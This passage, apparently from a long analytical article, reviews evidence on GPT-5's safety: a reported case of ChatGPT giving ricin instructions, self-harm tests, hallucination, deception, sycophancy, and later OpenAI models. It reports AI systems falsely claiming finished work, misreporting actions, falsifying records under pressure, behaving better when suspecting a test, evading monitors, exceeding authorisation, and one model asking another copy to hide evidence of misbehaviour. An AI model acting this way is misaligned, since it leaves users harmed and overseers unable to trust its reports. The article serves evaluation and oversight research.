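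In a more troubling case from early 2026, a user told ChatGPT they wanted to kill their parents and asked how to make ricin, a highly toxic poison. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions, according to 김 (2026), in *부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절*. Because the user had stated their purpose, the prompt was not dual-use, and OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal. By then GPT-5.2 had replaced the original GPT-5 as the default, so the case is better evidence of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked in practice than of how the model released in August 2025 behaved.

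The tests of biological risk may be a poor guide to the risk from poisons. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's category for high-risk dual-use biology covers help with self-replicating agents, such as viruses, but ricin does not replicate. OpenAI also focused its capability tests on biology because it considered biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. That focus is reasonable for preventing mass casualties, but poisoning one person takes far less skill than starting an epidemic.

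The model is also only one layer of protection. OpenAI said at launch that it would ban users who sought dangerous biological information and might report extreme cases to the police. In the cases the Journal described, OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities.

### Self-harm and the comparison with GPT-4o

The experiments in the safe-completions paper covered illicit behaviour, hate, erotic content and sensitive information, but not self-harm or eating disorders, so the results offer little guidance on those two subjects. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, published a test that focused on them.

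The Center sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%), according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 also answered some prompts that GPT-4o had refused. The Center concluded that safe-completions prevent unsafe answers less effectively than refusals and urged European regulators to intervene, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025).

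The difference between the models could be due to chance. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a z-score of about 1.4, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Because both models received the same prompts, a better test would look only at the prompts where just one model gave a harmful answer. GPT-5 gave the harmful answer on 11 more of these prompts than GPT-4o did. That difference would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 30 such prompts in total. Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* presented the result as settled, but these totals are not enough to settle it.

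Even a significant gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o would not show that safe-completions caused it, because the two models differ in far more than their safety training, as do o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Only OpenAI's controlled pair isolates the training method, and OpenAI did not report self-harm results for that pair. The Center's test is still a serious warning about GPT-5, because a model that gives harmful answers to about half of such prompts is unsafe for vulnerable people, whether or not its predecessor was better.

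The answers differed much more in how they ended. GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a gap too large to be due to chance. The Center saw this as a design that puts engagement before safety. Safe-completion training may also have contributed, since it rewards a model for offering alternatives, and GPT-5's answer about fireworks also ended with offers of further help.

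Whether such an offer does harm depends on what the model offers. In one answer in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, ChatGPT gave an extremely restrictive diet, calling it only an illustration and warning that it was unsafe without medical supervision. It then offered a five-day weight-loss plan of about 1,200 to 1,400 calories a day, which it described as nutritious and safe. The second plan was milder, but the answer still included the first, and the offer kept a potentially vulnerable user focused on losing weight. The Center similarly criticized GPT-5's warnings in general as a token gesture.

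### The October 2025 update for people in distress

The Center published its report on 14 October, 11 days after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default fast model, so its figures probably describe the earlier version. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the update by writing model answers, rating responses and advising on what a good response to someone in distress looks like. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with that of 15 August. The scores are the percentage of answers that an autograder found acceptable under OpenAI's policy:

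| Type of conversation | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis, mania or delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Sexual exploitation | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% |

The August scores support the Center's concern, since the model gave an unacceptable answer in almost a fifth of the difficult conversations about self-harm instructions. The two largest improvements, on mental health and emotional reliance, are probably overstated. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. Gains were smaller on the self-harm tests, which already existed. The update also improved the answers on sexual exploitation, but hardly changed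 those on threatening hate, the other category in which gpt-5-main had done significantly worse than GPT-4o.

OpenAI also estimated how often answers in real conversations fell short of its standards. Compared with the August version, such answers became 65% less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. These conversations are rare and hard to detect, so OpenAI warned that its estimates of how often they occur could change considerably. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users.

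Clinicians found the October version of GPT-5 much safer than GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm, whereas the Center had counted more harmful answers from an earlier version than from GPT-4o. Both studies covered self-harm but used different prompts and standards, and the change in GPT-5 between them may explain much of the difference. Because GPT-5's behavior changed considerably within two months, a claim that it was more or less safe than GPT-4o should specify when it was tested.

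It remains unclear after the update whether safe-completions were at fault in August. OpenAI attributed the improvement to more detailed guidance on mental health and to further training, which suggests that the original model lacked good rules for these conversations. A policy that focuses on whether an answer would help someone commit a crime is not enough to protect a user with delusions, whom the model may harm simply by agreeing.

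In December 2025, eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* reported that psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK had found troubling and sometimes dangerous advice in the free version of ChatGPT. Their finding is compatible with OpenAI's estimates, because a 65% reduction in failures still leaves about a third of them.

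## The claims about hallucination, deception and sycophancy

Outside tests only partly support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 made fewer factual errors than its predecessors. They found GPT-5 much better than o3 at staying faithful to a document it was given, but hardly better at answering short questions from memory. The evidence that GPT-5 was more honest about its own work and flattered users less comes mostly from OpenAI, which had trained the model on tasks very similar to some of the tests OpenAI used.

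### What the hallucination figures count

OpenAI measured factual accuracy on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web search switched on. OpenAI gave one pair of results in the launch post and two more in the system card:

| Measure | gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a factual error (launch post) | about 45% fewer | about 80% fewer |
| Answers with at least one major error (system card) | 44% fewer | 78% fewer |
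| Share of claims with a minor or major error (system card) | 26% lower | 65% lower |

The first two rows are probably the same results, since the numbers are so close. The launch post seems to have rounded them and omitted the word "major". The improvement per claim is smaller, especially for gpt-5-main. An answer counts as wrong if it contains at least one major error, so a model can improve on the per-answer measure just by making fewer claims. Short replies, which users complained about in August 2025, may therefore explain part of the gap. Major errors may also have fallen faster than minor ones.

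An autograder with web access looked for the errors. People who independently checked the claims for OpenAI agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed.

Random mistakes by the grader would make the improvement look smaller than it was. If it wrongly flagged 5% of each model's true claims, a real fall in errors from 10% to 5% would be measured as a fall from about 15% to 10%. Errors that the grader shares with GPT-5 would be a bigger problem, because the grader would not flag them.

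OpenAI also tested long answers with two public prompt sets, LongFact and FActScore, the second of which asks for biographies. o3 graded the answers by splitting each one into claims and checking them online. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not it could search while answering. A model writing a biography can leave out doubtful facts, which may be why gpt-5-thinking still made far fewer errors without search.

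### Memory, search and documents

SimpleQA asks short questions, each about one obscure fact. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of them incorrectly and o3 answered 46% incorrectly. Their accuracy was almost the same, so most of the improvement came from gpt-5-thinking declining to answer about 5% of the questions, while o3 declined almost none.

The gain for the fast model, gpt-5-main, was just as small and did not last. At launch, it was wrong on 47% of the questions, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. After the October 2025 update to how the model responds to people in distress, OpenAI measured its accuracy at 44% and its wrong answers at 52%, the same as GPT-4o's results in the launch tests.

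*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the reasoning models. The researchers, who work at OpenAI's competitor Google, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates and faulty reference answers. GPT-5 answered 50.9% correctly and o3 51.6%, but GPT-5 declined more often and so answered about 44% wrongly, compared with 48% for o3. With tools such as search, models scored nearly perfectly.

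Another Google benchmark tests several kinds of factual accuracy separately. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reported these accuracy scores:

| Task | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at length from a supplied document | 69.6% | 36.2% |
| Answering hard questions with a search tool | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Answering questions about images | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Recalling facts without tools | 55.8% | 57.1% |

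The differences on images and recall are within the margin of error. The large difference is on supplied documents, and it helps explain OpenAI's results with search, since a model that searches has to report accurately what it finds. But o3 also seems to have been a weak baseline on this task, as the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 scored 45.6%, well above o3. The gain did not carry over to the next model, GPT-5.1, which scored 50.0% on documents and 62.4% with search.

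Search helps less with specialist questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, models had to cite a source for each claim, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. Without search, the hallucination rate was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 64.8% for its thinking version. The rate for the newer GPT-5.2 with thinking was 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it.

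On questions about research papers, search cut GPT-5.2's faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited sources still did not support 51.6% of the model's claims. This standard is stricter than OpenAI's because a true claim with the wrong citation also fails. Fan and colleagues did not test GPT-4o or o3, so their results show how much error remained in GPT-5 but cannot show how much OpenAI had reduced it.

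### Why models guess

A month after the launch, OpenAI published an explanation of why hallucinations persist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them first to pre-training. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors, when half the examples are of each kind. A language model can do this sorting if it treats statements to which it assigns a high enough probability as valid. The paper proves that

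error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text. The last two terms are usually small. A birthday, for instance, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore often produce false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

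Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage it. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the guess would earn 2p − 1 points on average, and guessing would be better only when p was above one half.

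OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, illustrates this with two small models on SimpleQA. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Ranking the two by accuracy would still put o4-mini first, with 24% to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%.

The full-size model changed much less, as its 5% abstention rate shows. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 expert-level questions without tools and told them to answer only if confident. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

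That rate is not comparable with the 40% on SimpleQA, because Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by the questions a model did not get fully right, whereas OpenAI divides them by all questions. By OpenAI's method, GPT-5's 81% would be about 49%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but a hallucination rate of 48% by the benchmark's definition. In its summary *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, attributes the difference to the GPT-5 models' tendency to guess.

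### Deception

OpenAI calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. o3 sometimes wrote that it had finished a task when it had not, or described actions it had never taken. OpenAI thinks reinforcement learning can teach this, because a grader that misses some false reports will sometimes reward a confident one.

To counter it, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting so. Some were programming jobs with an insuperable obstacle, such as missing network access. In others OpenAI disabled the model's tools, or removed something essential from the request, such as the image that a question was about. It then compared the model with o3:

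| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on impossible programming tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Confident answers about missing images | 86.7% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model recognised (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was much smaller on the last, AbstentionBench, a benchmark from other researchers that covers many kinds of unanswerable question. gpt-5-thinking still missed almost half of these questions. The training clearly worked on the situations OpenAI designed it for, but this result suggests that it only partly carried over to others.

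To check behaviour in real use, OpenAI had a monitor read the model's chain of thought in a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. The monitor flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's answers and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labelled examples, 81% of the answers it flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive answers (its recall).

The monitor's precision depends on how common deception is, so it may not be 81% in real traffic. Suppose the monitor still catches 84% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Then about 1.3% of gpt-5-thinking's answers would be deceptive, and only 53% of its flagged answers would actually be deceptive. For o3, the deception rate would be about 4.6%, and this higher rate would raise the precision to 80%. In this example, false alarms make up a larger share of gpt-5-thinking's flags than of o3's, so comparing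 their flag rates understates GPT-5's improvement.

The flag rate would understate deception if the monitor's recall had fallen. If the monitor caught only 42% of gpt-5-thinking's deceptive answers, a flag rate of 2.1% could mean that 5% were deceptive, close to o3's level. Recall could fall if GPT-5's chain of thought revealed less about its behaviour. OpenAI tested this in an April 2026 addition to the system card and found that monitors could infer more from GPT-5's reasoning than from o3's, averaged across 24 test environments. The halving of the flag rate therefore probably reflects a real improvement. This result applies only to the reasoning model, since the fast model has no chain of thought to monitor.

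### Outside tests and awareness of being tested

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert and deceptive behaviour, also found less deception in gpt-5-thinking than in o3. According to the system card, gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively in about 4% of its test runs and o3 in 8%. Apollo designed the tests to provoke deception, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. In one test, the model was under pressure to falsify records, for example to keep an aircraft in service. It did so 3.4% of the time when its goal was mildly worded, and 20.7% of the time when the instructions called the goal its "sole measure of success".

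gpt-5-thinking often reasoned about what the grader wanted or what the test was for. It did so less often in the runs where it acted deceptively, which suggests that it behaves better when it suspects a test. This is only a correlation, and the model sometimes deceived even after considering that possibility. It does make the 4% harder to interpret. OpenAI's figures from real conversations are useful here, because they do not come from staged tests.

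METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had three weeks with gpt-5-thinking before its release. Among other things, it examined whether the model could deliberately underperform to hide its abilities. METR used a monitor built on o4-mini to review 789 runs, and this turned up no clear evidence of such behaviour. METR's staff also read the model's reasoning themselves and found that it sometimes identified the situation as a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named METR and the exact task, though in others it guessed wrong.

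METR concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to be able to strategically mislead researchers about its capabilities. This conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly pressured the model to hide bad behaviour in its chain of thought. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the automated review detected many cases of cheating. The two findings are compatible, since a model can exploit a flaw in a task without planning to conceal its abilities.

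### Sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. It soon withdrew the update and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI says that system prompts influence a model less than post-training does, so it trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, scoring answers to typical conversations for the behaviour and using the score as a reward signal.

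On a fixed set of prompts likely to draw out flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

A score that served as a training target is weak evidence of success, because the model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects, such as gushing praise, and keep subtler forms, such as accepting a user's version of a quarrel. The same scorer would miss those forms again in testing, and OpenAI does not say whether it used the same one for both. The results from real users show that the improvement extends beyond a fixed list of prompts, but they can't rule out that the scoring missed some kinds of flattery. They also predate the "warmer" version of 15 August.

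OpenAI's own later tests suggest that a model can score well on sycophancy tests and still fail where agreement is most dangerous. In deliberately difficult conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, the 15 August version of GPT-5 usually gave unacceptable answers.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) independently tested ten models for sycophancy, using 504 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions altered so that each required a proof of a false statement. One original problem, for example, required a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version required a proof that it has none. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model failed to notice that the statement was false and produced a "proof". GPT-5 did this 29% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten models. OpenAI's o4-mini did it 46.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 70.2%.

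Some of these failures are due to the difficulty of the problems rather than deference to the user. On problems requiring a full proof, GPT-5 accepted the false statement 47.7% of the time when it could not solve the original, and 21.5% of the time when it could. The second figure is the better measure of sycophancy, because in those cases the model had shown it could do the mathematics. Petrov and colleagues ran every model at its maximum reasoning effort, so the results are weak evidence about the fast model. Accepting a false theorem is also quite different from praising a bad business plan or taking a user's side in an argument, which are closer to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

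### Honesty in OpenAI's later models

Deception did not decline steadily after GPT-5's improvement over o3. In June 2026, METR (2026) discussed incidents OpenAI had reported with GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had also reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. METR saw substantial awareness of being tested, and warned that further training might simply make models better at evading monitors. It thought ordinary pre-release tests could not check for this, because outsiders would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

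OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of concerns about its honesty. In testing, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users. A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to train GPT-5 not to make false reports about completed work, among other faults.
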